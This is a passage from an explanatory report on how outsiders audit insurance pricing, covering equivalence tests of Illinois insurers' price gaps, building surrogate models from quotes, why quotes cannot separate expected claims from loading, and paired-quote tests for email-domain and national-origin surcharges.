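Dividing the change in the coefficient on average loss by the coefficient itself can even reverse the order of the insurers' price gaps. State Farm Mutual had a gap of 25 per cent but was not flagged, because its coefficient changed by only 7.4 per cent. USAA Casualty was flagged with a gap of 9.5 per cent, because its prices rose so little with average loss that a small change was 11.5 per cent of the coefficient. A regulator would learn more from the test if it used an actual rating factor, such as a credit-based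 score, and claims costs instead of prices.

### Pass, fail or insufficient information

Huang and Hooker apply their equivalence test to the price gaps themselves. An insurer passes if the 90 per cent confidence interval for its gap lies entirely within a margin chosen in advance, and fails if the interval lies entirely outside it. If the interval is partly inside and partly outside the margin, the result is "insufficient information".

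They apply two margins, and an insurer must satisfy both:

- The dollar gap must be below $18.51, which is 5 per cent of the average premium of $370.
- The ratio between the two groups' prices must be between 0.80 and 1.25.

All 34 insurers fail. The gaps range from $34 a year at Garrison, a subsidiary of USAA, to $158 at Metropolitan Property and Casualty. Since Huang and Hooker calculate every dollar gap from the same $370 average, the dollar margin is really a limit of 5 per cent, much stricter than the ratio. Their published intervals give these results for each margin on its own:

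| Verdict | Dollar margin | Ratio margin |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0 | 17 |
| Insufficient information | 0 | 8 |
| Fail | 34 | 9 |

Garrison's interval runs from about 8 to 11 per cent, or $28 to $39, which is well within the ratio margin and fails only the dollar margin. At the other extreme, Metropolitan Property and Casualty's interval runs from 37 to 49 per cent and fails both. In Huang and Hooker's full results, eight intervals cross the upper ratio limit and nine lie entirely above it, although they write that no interval approaches it. A regulator that adopted only the ratio margin would clear half of the insurers.

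### What the Illinois verdicts mean

A fail means that one driver pays more in majority-minority zip codes than average losses and a Chicago adjustment can explain. It doesn't show that the insurer charges more than that driver would cost to insure. Lynch's objections about mileage and policy limits apply equally to the new analysis, because better standard errors cannot correct a poor measure of risk. Also, the loss data are from 2012 to 2014, while the prices are from 2017.

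With only two control variables, the regression explains on average just 44 per cent of the variation in an insurer's prices between zip codes. The Chicago adjustment treats a dense suburb and a farming town alike, because both are outside the city. This probably matters for Country Mutual. ProPublica found no gap in its prices within Chicago, but Huang and Hooker's estimate for the whole state is 30 per cent, so most of that gap must come from zip codes outside the city. An insurer may or may not have good evidence that its suburban customers cost more than its rural ones.

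Using a single driver could also make the gap look smaller than it is for real drivers. The teacher has excellent credit in every zip code, so her quotes show only the effect of location. If minority drivers have lower credit-based scores on average, they may pay more for that reason too.

Huang and Hooker present the results as an illustration of their method, not as a definitive audit of any insurer. A regulator could run the same tests with each company's expected claims costs in place of the state averages. That adjustment removed about nine-tenths of the difference for Luton. The Illinois gaps might shrink by much less, because British and American insurers use different rating factors.

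## Reconstructing a pricing model from its quotes

With enough quotes from one insurer, an outsider can try to rebuild the model behind them, either to predict what the insurer would quote a new customer or to learn why it charges what it does, especially how much of each price is expected claims and how much is loading. Insurers have been able to predict each other's prices fairly accurately for years. Quotes alone generally cannot explain why an insurer charges those prices, however many the outsider collects, though they can settle some narrower questions.

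### Training a surrogate model on quotes

A *surrogate model* is a model trained on an insurer's quotes to imitate its prices. An outsider can build one like this:

1. Send many requests to the insurer's quote form, and record the answers and the price each time.
2. Set some of the quotes aside.
3. Fit a model, such as boosted trees, that predicts the price from the answers.
4. Compare its predictions with the quotes set aside.

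Computer security researchers call reconstructing a model from its outputs *model extraction*. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) lists what it requires: a system that answers queries, valid inputs to send, enough queries for the complexity of the model, visible outputs, and a computer to fit the copy. Insurance quotes suit the purpose because a quote of 512.37 gives the model's exact output, whereas a lender's refusal shows only that an applicant fell below some threshold. Valid inputs are harder to supply, because the outsider controls the answers on the form but not the data that the insurer looks up.

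The number of quotes needed depends on the structure of the tariff. A tariff with four rating factors of ten values each has 10,000 possible combinations of values. If the outsider knows that the price is a base rate multiplied by one relativity per factor, they can work out all 10,000 prices from 37 quotes, one for the base and nine more for each factor. If every combination could have its own price, they would need all 10,000 quotes.

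In practice the outsider doesn't know the structure. Milliman's *Analysing competitor tariffs with machine learning* (2015), by an actuarial consulting firm, lists what a quote leaves hidden:

- which factors the tariff uses, and how it groups their values
- how it groups car models
- which interactions it includes
- whether it uses purchased data, some of which may not be public
- whether it adds fixed amounts as well as multiplying
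- whether the price is the sum of several formulas, such as one for ordinary claims and one for very large ones
- whether the underlying model is a GLM at all.

Even a single fixed fee can distort the relativities an outsider infers from quotes. Suppose a tariff starts from 400, multiplies by 1.8 for young drivers and by 1.3 for city drivers, and adds a fee of 30. The quotes are 430 for the base driver, 750 for a young driver, 550 for a city driver and 966 for a young city driver. An outsider who divides 750 by 430 gets a relativity of 1.74 for young drivers instead of 1.8. The four quotes fit equally well a tariff with no fee and a small interaction that adds 0.7 per cent for young city drivers. More quotes would help tell the two tariffs apart, because the one without a fee would need another small ad hoc interaction for every new combination.

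Milliman used a combination of many decision trees, so it did not have to guess the structure of the pricing model. It collected 20,000 motor quotes from a website and fitted the trees using every variable it had about the driver and the car. On quotes not used for fitting, the average error was 4 per cent. Half of the predictions were within 3.2 per cent of the true price and about 95 per cent were within 10 per cent, but 0.7 per cent were wrong by more than 20 per cent. The firm expected to do better with more quotes, or with separate models for the three types of cover that made up the price.

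That study is more than ten years old, and companies now sell such models as a service. Consumer Intelligence's *Machine Learning and AI for Insurance Pricing* advertises boosted trees with more than 250 input variables.

An error of 4 per cent is small for a company that wants to know where it stands in the market, since rivals' prices for the same driver can easily differ by 10 to 30 per cent. But it is large for an auditor who wants to know the effect of one attribute. On a price of €500 it comes to €20, while in the 2024 Italian audit by Rondina and colleagues, the cheapest quotes for a man and an otherwise identical woman were within €5 of each other in 89 per cent of pairs. The auditor should therefore request both quotes instead of predicting them.

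### Choosing which profiles to request

Websites limit how many requests an outsider can send, so it matters which customer profiles the outsider invents. Fischer (2026), in *Recursive Model Improvement via Active Learning in Non-Life Pricing*, simulated this problem with data on 53,502 Spanish motor policies. He trained a boosted model on the premiums to serve as a competitor's pricing model. He then trained a second model to imitate it, using about 5,000 initial quotes and 5,000 more each week for ten weeks.

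Most of the strategies he reports on used sweeps. A sweep starts from one driver and changes one factor at a time, for example trying every age from 18 to 80, while everything else stays the same. Some strategies picked the starting drivers at random, and others picked those for whom the imitation seemed least certain or least accurate. Another strategy, which took 90 per cent of its profiles from real policies and 10 per cent from sweeps, predicted prices better than all the strategies based on sweeps.

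Sweeps miss interactions because they change one factor at a time. A sweep that starts from a 45-year-old with a small car produces young drivers with small cars and 45-year-olds with powerful ones. No profile combines a young driver with a powerful car, so the imitation can't learn that the competitor charges such drivers an extra 20 per cent. It can learn this only from a sweep that happens to start from a young driver or a powerful car. Real policies contain these combinations in their natural proportions.

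The test also favoured profiles that resembled real policies, because Fischer measured accuracy on 5,000 real policies. For young drivers alone, the best sweep strategy was the one that concentrated on profiles with large errors. An insurer can take realistic profiles from its own customers, but an outside auditor would need a public dataset or a survey. The simulated competitor also priced by how long a customer had stayed, which nobody can vary on a form for new customers.

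Fischer also simulated changes in the competitor's prices, such as a 20 per cent surcharge for young drivers. Discarding all the old quotes was not always best, because most of them were still correct. An imitation built over several weeks can therefore mix old and new prices and still have a low average error, but be wrong about the customers whose prices have changed.

Sweeps remain useful for an audit because, like paired profiles, they isolate the effect of one factor. Fischer's result concerns predicting the price for a typical customer.

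### Why an accurate imitation may use different factors

Suppose an insurer ignores age and prices by the number of years since drivers passed their driving test. If every driver in the outsider's data passed at 18, a surrogate model that uses only age will predict every price in the data perfectly. But its prediction will be badly wrong for a 40-year-old who passed last year, and anyone who reads the model will conclude that the insurer prices by age.

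Real customers' characteristics are correlated, so a surrogate model trained on quotes for realistic profiles can predict prices well without showing which factors the insurer uses. Older drivers, for example, usually have more experience. To separate the effects of age and experience, an outsider has to request quotes for some unusual drivers, such as older people who have just started driving.

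A factor can be important in a copy of a pricing model without being important in the original. This problem is well known outside insurance. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) discusses ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, a secret formula that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, and race appeared to matter in the formula, but the linear model may have used race in place of something correlated with it.

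The opposite error is worse for an auditor looking for a prohibited factor. *How do I fool you?* (2019) proves that an explanation can match a model perfectly and still be misleading. This can happen when the permitted factors contain enough information to reconstruct a prohibited one. The explanation then uses only permitted factors, even though the model uses the prohibited one directly.

Many different models can be about equally accurate. This is called the *Rashomon effect*, a name that *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) traces to the statistician Leo Breiman, who took it in 2001 from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compares the ten best models for each of 81 datasets. In one case, two models had nearly identical accuracy, but the same factor ranked first of 20 in importance in one and eleventh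 in the other.

In *When stakes are high*, Henckaerts, Antonio and Côté (2020) show how closely a simple model can copy a complex insurance model. They fitted boosted trees to claim counts from six motor portfolios, then turned each boosted model into a GLM by grouping each factor's values into bands, much as insurers do to get tables from a complex model. If a factor's values all fell into one band, the GLM left that factor out. On average, the GLMs reproduced 90 per cent of the variation in the boosted models' predictions, with a range of 78 to 99 per cent.

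On the Belgian portfolio the figure was 94 per cent, even though the boosted model used the driver's sex slightly and the GLM had dropped it. Someone who saw only the GLM would think that sex played no part. This simplification is harmless for predicting claims, but not for checking compliance with a law that bans any use of sex in prices. The two models' predictions also differed widely for one invented high-risk driver, for whom the GLM predicted 0.386 claims a year and the boosted model 0.285.

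Henckaerts and colleagues could query the original model without limit and fitted the GLM to actual claims, advantages that an outsider lacks. They also tried simpler copies fitted only to the boosted model's predictions, which is closer to what an outsider does with prices. A linear copy reproduced 75 per cent of the variation on average, and a small decision tree 78 per cent.

Even an exact copy of a pricing model would not show how the original works internally. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) presents a method that can copy some tree-based models exactly and certify that the copy always gives the same answer. A large forest of trees often contains redundant parts, so the exact copy may be a single, much smaller tree. The method needs explanations of what change to the input would alter the result, and insurers' quote forms don't provide them.

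For an audit, it matters that a surrogate can match a model's predictions closely and still predict real outcomes poorly. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted linear surrogates to neural networks. Some matched the networks' predictions closely but lost most of the networks' accuracy advantage over simple models, and a few predicted the real outcomes worse than a linear model fitted directly to the data. The gap is wider in insurance because the surrogate imitates prices, which include the loading as well as the insurer's estimate of claims.

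### Why quotes don't separate cost from loading

Suppose an outsider has a perfect surrogate, which gives the correct price for every possible customer. It predicts 500 for one driver and 600 for another. At least two explanations fit:

| | Quote | Explanation A: cost | Explanation A: loading | Explanation B: cost | Explanation B: loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First driver | 500 | 400 | 25% | 400 | 25% |
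| Second driver | 600 | 480 | 25% | 400 | 50% |

The quotes are identical whether the price difference follows cost (explanation A) or is all loading, perhaps because of price optimisation (explanation B).

Quotes therefore don't identify the pure premium. To see why more of them wouldn't help, write the price of a customer with characteristics *x* as:

*P*(*x*) = *C*(*x*) × *M*(*x*)

Here *C* is the expected claims cost and *M* is the multiplier that adds the loading. Now take any positive function *h*(*x*), multiply every cost by it and divide every multiplier by it. The price doesn't change:

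[*C*(*x*) × *h*(*x*)] × [*M*(*x*) / *h*(*x*)] = *P*(*x*)

Each choice of *h* gives a different explanation of the same prices. More quotes make *P* more precise but don't narrow down *h*. In the fixed-fee puzzle, by contrast, extra quotes favoured one answer.

An auditor can infer drivers' relative costs from their quotes by making an assumption about the loading. If the insurer used the same multiplier for everyone, a driver quoted 600 would cost 600/500 = 1.2 times as much to insure as a driver quoted 500. The costs themselves would still be unknown, since 300 and 360 have the same ratio as 400 and 480. But an auditor who suspects price optimisation can't assume equal multipliers, because the audit is meant to test whether they are equal.

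A weaker assumption is that the *loss ratio*, which for a single customer is the expected claims cost divided by the price, falls within a certain range. If it is between 0.6 and 0.9 for both drivers, the expected claims cost is between 300 and 450 for the first and between 360 and 540 for the second. Both could cost 400 to insure, or the second could cost less than the first, at 360 against 450.

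With these limits, the outsider can rule out equal costs only if one price is more than 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 times the other. Tighter limits would rule them out at smaller price differences. If the outsider knew that both loss ratios were between 0.7 and 0.8, the first driver would cost at most 400 and the second at least 420, so part of the price difference would have to reflect cost.

Such limits have to come from outside the quotes. An insurer's published loss ratio is not enough, because it averages many customers. Two customers who pay the same price could have loss ratios of 0.5 and 1.0, which average 0.75.

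### Estimating vets' bills from pet insurance quotes

Goffard and colleagues tried to recover expected claims from quotes anyway, for an insurer that wants to enter a market where it has no claims records. Their application is French pet insurance, which pays for veterinary treatment. They take one kind of dog at a time and use the fact that insurers offer many levels of cover for it. For yearly vets' bills of *X*, a policy pays:

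*g*(*X*) = min(max(*rX* – *d*, 0), *l*)

The policy reimburses a share *r* of the bills, subtracts a deductible *d* and pays no more than a limit *l*. One insurer quoted €221.34 a year for a two-year-old Australian shepherd with 60 per cent reimbursement, no deductible and a limit of €1,100. It quoted €739.27 for full reimbursement with a €75 deductible and a limit of €2,500.

Quotes at different levels of cover can help an outsider tell whether an insurer expects rare, large bills or frequent, small ones. Suppose one dog has a 10 per cent chance of a bill of 2,000, and another has a 50 per cent chance of a bill of 400. Both cost 200 on average. A deductible of 100 reduces the expected payment to 190 for the first dog and 150 for the second. If the insurer sets prices by multiplying the expected payment by a constant, the deductible lowers the price by 5 per cent for the first dog and 25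 per cent for the second.

The method searches for a description of the bills that fits the quotes:

1. Choose candidate values for how often the dog needs treatment and how much it costs.
2. Simulate many years of bills and calculate the pure premium of every policy on offer.
3. Fit a rule that links pure premiums to quoted prices. The only requirement is that a higher pure premium never leads to a lower price.
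4. Compare the prices that this rule gives with the actual quotes. Keep the candidate if they are close enough.
5. Repeat with new candidates near the successful ones, and accept smaller and smaller errors.

The rule in step 3 is an *isotonic regression*. Suppose a candidate gives three policies pure premiums of 100, 120 and 150, and their quotes are 180, 240 and 220. The last two quotes are in the wrong order, so the regression replaces both with their average, 230, which leaves an error of 10 on each. A candidate that reversed the order of those two pure premiums would fit all three quotes exactly.

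The fit depends only on the order of the pure premiums. If the candidate's values were 50, 60 and 75 instead, the error would be the same. The problem has no unique solution because a given set of quotes has a finite number of possible orders but infinitely many candidate values. Goffard and colleagues therefore penalise candidates whose loss ratios fall outside a chosen range, in their case 40 to 70 per cent. They suggest that a new insurer could get such figures by talking to brokers, competitors and reinsurers. With that range, a quote of 180 implies a cost between 72 and 126, so the candidate with 50 is penalised.

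The *Online supplement for "Market-based insurance ratemaking"* (2025) shows how much limits on the loss ratio improve estimates made from quotes. It tests the method on three policies with different cover and a known pattern of bills. The method recovered the pattern from the pure premiums themselves, but almost nothing from quoted prices alone, because too many combinations of values put the policies in the right order. Adding limits of 70 and 90 per cent on the loss ratio narrowed the estimates to a range that included the true values, though not at its centre.

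The supplement also includes a test with unequal loadings. The three pure premiums are 3.71, 3.40 and 3.63, and the insurers multiply them by 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. The prices are then 4.08, 4.08 and 4.72, so the policy with the highest expected cost is no longer the most expensive. Without limits on the loss ratio, the method selected the wrong values, because costs and prices were no longer in the same order under the true ones. Price optimisation could have this effect whenever it gives the cheaper risk a large enough loading.

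For the application to real data, Goffard and colleagues collected 1,080 quotes from five insurers in May 2024. The quotes covered four breeds at three ages, with 90 quotes for each of the 12 combinations. For a four-year-old Australian shepherd, the researchers compared three statistical models of the bills. The average bills in this table follow from their other estimates.

| Model of bill sizes | Treatments a year | Average bill | Yearly bills | Average loss ratio |
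|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, fixed spread | 0.31 | About €770 | €239 | 0.62 |
| Gamma | 0.16 | About €1,370 | €225 | 0.66 |
| Lognormal, estimated spread | 5.30 | About €80 | €423 | 0.62 |

Under one model, the dog needs treatment about once in six years, and under another, more than five times a year. The model with frequent small bills fitted somewhat worse, but all three fitted much less closely than in simulations, a sign that some of the assumptions are wrong. The models agreed much better on how the policies rank by pure premium, so Goffard and colleagues call the choice between them somewhat arbitrary. An insurer can perhaps accept this if it only wants to see where its policies rank among its rivals' prices, but an auditor who wants to know what the dog's treatment costs can't.

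The estimated loss ratios were around 62 to 65 per cent for all 12 kinds of dog. This doesn't show that the insurers earn similar margins on each, because the method required loss ratios to fall within a fairly narrow range. The method also ranked French bulldogs as the most expensive breed to treat. That may well be true, but if insurers added a larger loading for French bulldogs, the method could wrongly count it as higher treatment costs.

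Goffard and colleagues doubt that their method would work for motor or home insurance without further research. It estimates two quantities for one kind of customer at a time, and each kind needs its own set of quotes. Motor and home tariffs depend on many factors, so there are many kinds of customer to cover. Some motor policies also lack the variety of cover that the method needs. Cosconati, Xin and colleagues (2026) report in *Competing under Information Heterogeneity* that hardly any Italian motor liability policies have a deductible, and that claims almost never exceed the compulsory minimum limits.

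### Tests that hold the risk fixed

An auditor can use quotes to detect a difference in loading by finding two requests with the same expected claims. If changing an attribute that cannot affect risk raises a quote from 500 to 530, the extra 30 does not cover expected claims. It may still cover a difference in expenses, result from other data that changed along with the attribute, or be noise.

Reporters from the British newspaper The Sun requested quotes for drivers who differed only in their email address. On one comparison website, the insurer Admiral quoted £467.04 with a Hotmail address and £435.68 with a Gmail one, according to Computing's *Admiral Insurance found to give higher quotes to Hotmail users*. Opening a new email account doesn't change how someone drives, but Admiral said that some email domains are associated with more accidents.

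The test shows that the insurer charges the same driver different prices depending on which email address they enter, even though the driver's own risk is the same. It doesn't show that the difference is unrelated to expected claims. Hotmail users as a group may have more accidents than Gmail users, which would raise the insurer's estimate of claims for anyone who enters a Hotmail address. To rule this out, the auditor would need claims records by email domain.

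Expenses are another possible explanation. *Admiral charges Hotmail users more for car insurance* mentions that some domains are associated with more early cancellations or even fraud. Suppose an early cancellation costs an insurer 150, and users of one email service cancel 20 percentage points more often. The insurer would expect to spend an average of 30 more on each of them, almost the whole difference that The Sun found. MoneySavingExpert (2018), a consumer advice website, repeated the experiment with three email addresses on three comparison sites. Some insurers again seemed to change their quotes with the email address, but not in a consistent pattern.

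An attribute can also be linked to data that outsiders can't see. DutchNews.nl's *If you live at 83A, your insurance might be more expensive* (2015) reports that a man in The Hague paid €105 more for car insurance than his neighbour, and the only difference was that he lived at number 83A and the neighbour at 83. One insurer explained that prices vary within a street that has different sorts of housing, so the letter may simply have led to a different entry in a database.

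Admiral's *What personal data we collect about you* lists data the company gets from outside the application form, including the value of the applicant's home, the local flood risk, the type of device and its internet address. These can change between quotes without appearing on the form. An auditor who requests one quote on a phone and the other on a laptop has therefore changed the device type as well as the answer under test.

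The test is stronger when the auditor can rule out particular explanations in advance. The consumer organisation Which? (2016) requested quotes from 15 British insurers for two 32-year-old drivers in south London with the same car. One was born in Britain and the other had lived there since the age of ten, so neither had learned to drive under foreign traffic rules. Ten insurers quoted both drivers the same price, and four added less than 1 per cent for the second. Hastings Direct quoted £766.92 for the driver born in Britain and £994.19 for the other, 30 per cent more.

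This still doesn't prove that the two groups have equal claims. But Which? argued that the insurers may have broken equality law, which forbids discrimination by national origin. Where the law bans a factor regardless of the cost data, the auditor only has to show that changing the factor changes the price, and doesn't have to separate cost from loading.

The Italian audit found that insurers added a surcharge for drivers born in Laos, even though the insurers had too few such customers to estimate their risk.

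A customer whose policy is due for renewal can run a different kind of test by comparing the renewal price with a new-customer quote from the same insurer on the same day. The driver, the car and the coming year are identical, so the expected claims are too. Any difference in price must come from the loading, including the cost of winning a new customer, or from things the insurer knows about its existing customers but doesn't ask new ones.

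### What claims, renewal records and purchased data would add

Claims records tell an outsider whether customers who pay more also cost more. Cosconati and colleagues had such records for Italian motor insurance, from a survey by the supervisor IVASS that follows drivers even when they change insurers. They studied 124,428 policies that new customers in the province of Rome bought between 2013 and 2021. For each insurer, they assumed that:

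price = *α* + *β* × estimated cost

Here *β* is the amount by which the price rises when the insurer's estimate of a customer's cost rises by €1. They used several years of claims to work out what different drivers really cost, then calculated:

*β* = variance of prices / covariance of prices and true costs

An outsider can calculate the variance from prices alone but needs claims data to calculate the covariance. Suppose half of an insurer's customers pay 500 and half pay 600, so the variance is 2,500. If the two groups cost the insurer 400 and 480 in claims, the covariance is 2,000 and *β* is 2,500/2,000 = 1.25, which matches a loading of 25 per cent. If they cost 400 and 420, the covariance is only 500 and *β* is 5.

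In Rome, *β* ranged from 1.19 to 3.00 between insurers. Cosconati and colleagues also estimated how accurately each insurer predicts costs. The two least accurate insurers had errors more than 50 per cent larger than those of the most accurate one.

These results depend on the model as well as the claims. Under the model, any price difference between two drivers with the same true cost comes from errors in the insurer's estimate, but price optimisation could produce the same pattern. In the example with costs of 400 and 420, the model would imply that the insurer reacts very strongly to a small difference in risk, but an investigator might reasonably suspect that most of the extra 100 in price follows demand. The investigator can raise this possibility because the claims show that the costs differ by only 20.

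Quotes are useful even to someone with claims records. The Italian data contain only the prices that customers accepted, and people accept low offers more often than high ones, so Cosconati and colleagues had to use a model of customer choice to estimate what insurers had offered everyone else. The recorded factors explained only about half of the variation in premiums, partly because each insurer uses some factors that the survey lacks and partly because sales agents give discounts. Test quotes would show the offers directly, along with every answer on the form.

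Reliable comparisons also need a lot of claims. Suppose two groups average 0.08 and 0.096 claims per year of cover, a 20 per cent difference in cost if their average claims are the same size. By the usual rule for sample sizes, a researcher would need about 5,400 years of cover from each group to detect the difference in claim counts reliably. If the standard deviation of claim size equalled its mean, detecting the difference in total cost would take about twice as many years. Nobody could collect this much data for every small group in a tariff.

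Renewal records help split the loading further. The Dutch data in *Customer Price Sensitivities in Competitive Automobile Insurance Markets* include the renewal price after the insurer has updated the customer's risk factors but before any other change. If the updated price is 480, the cheapest rival charges 528 and the insurer offers the customer 504, the insurer has added 5 per cent for reasons other than the update. Across many customers, a researcher can check whether such increases are larger where rivals are expensive. Renewal records also show differences that new quotes don't, such as the average €91 discount for new customers in the Italian market, according to earlier research by Cosconati.

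A researcher with one insurer's internal records can combine them with rivals' prices. Jin and Vasserman did this in their study of an American monitoring programme, and the combined data let them estimate how much drivers cost to insure and how drivers choose between insurers.

Purchased data mostly help an outsider imitate the pricing model more accurately. Many insurers group thousands of car models in their own way, and an outsider has to infer the groups from quotes. In Germany the industry shares one classification, so the outsider can look up each car's group and needs far fewer quotes. If an insurer uses a commercial credit score, an auditor could recruit real drivers, obtain their scores with their consent and compare their quotes. This would show how much the score changes the price, but not whether the change matches a difference in claims.
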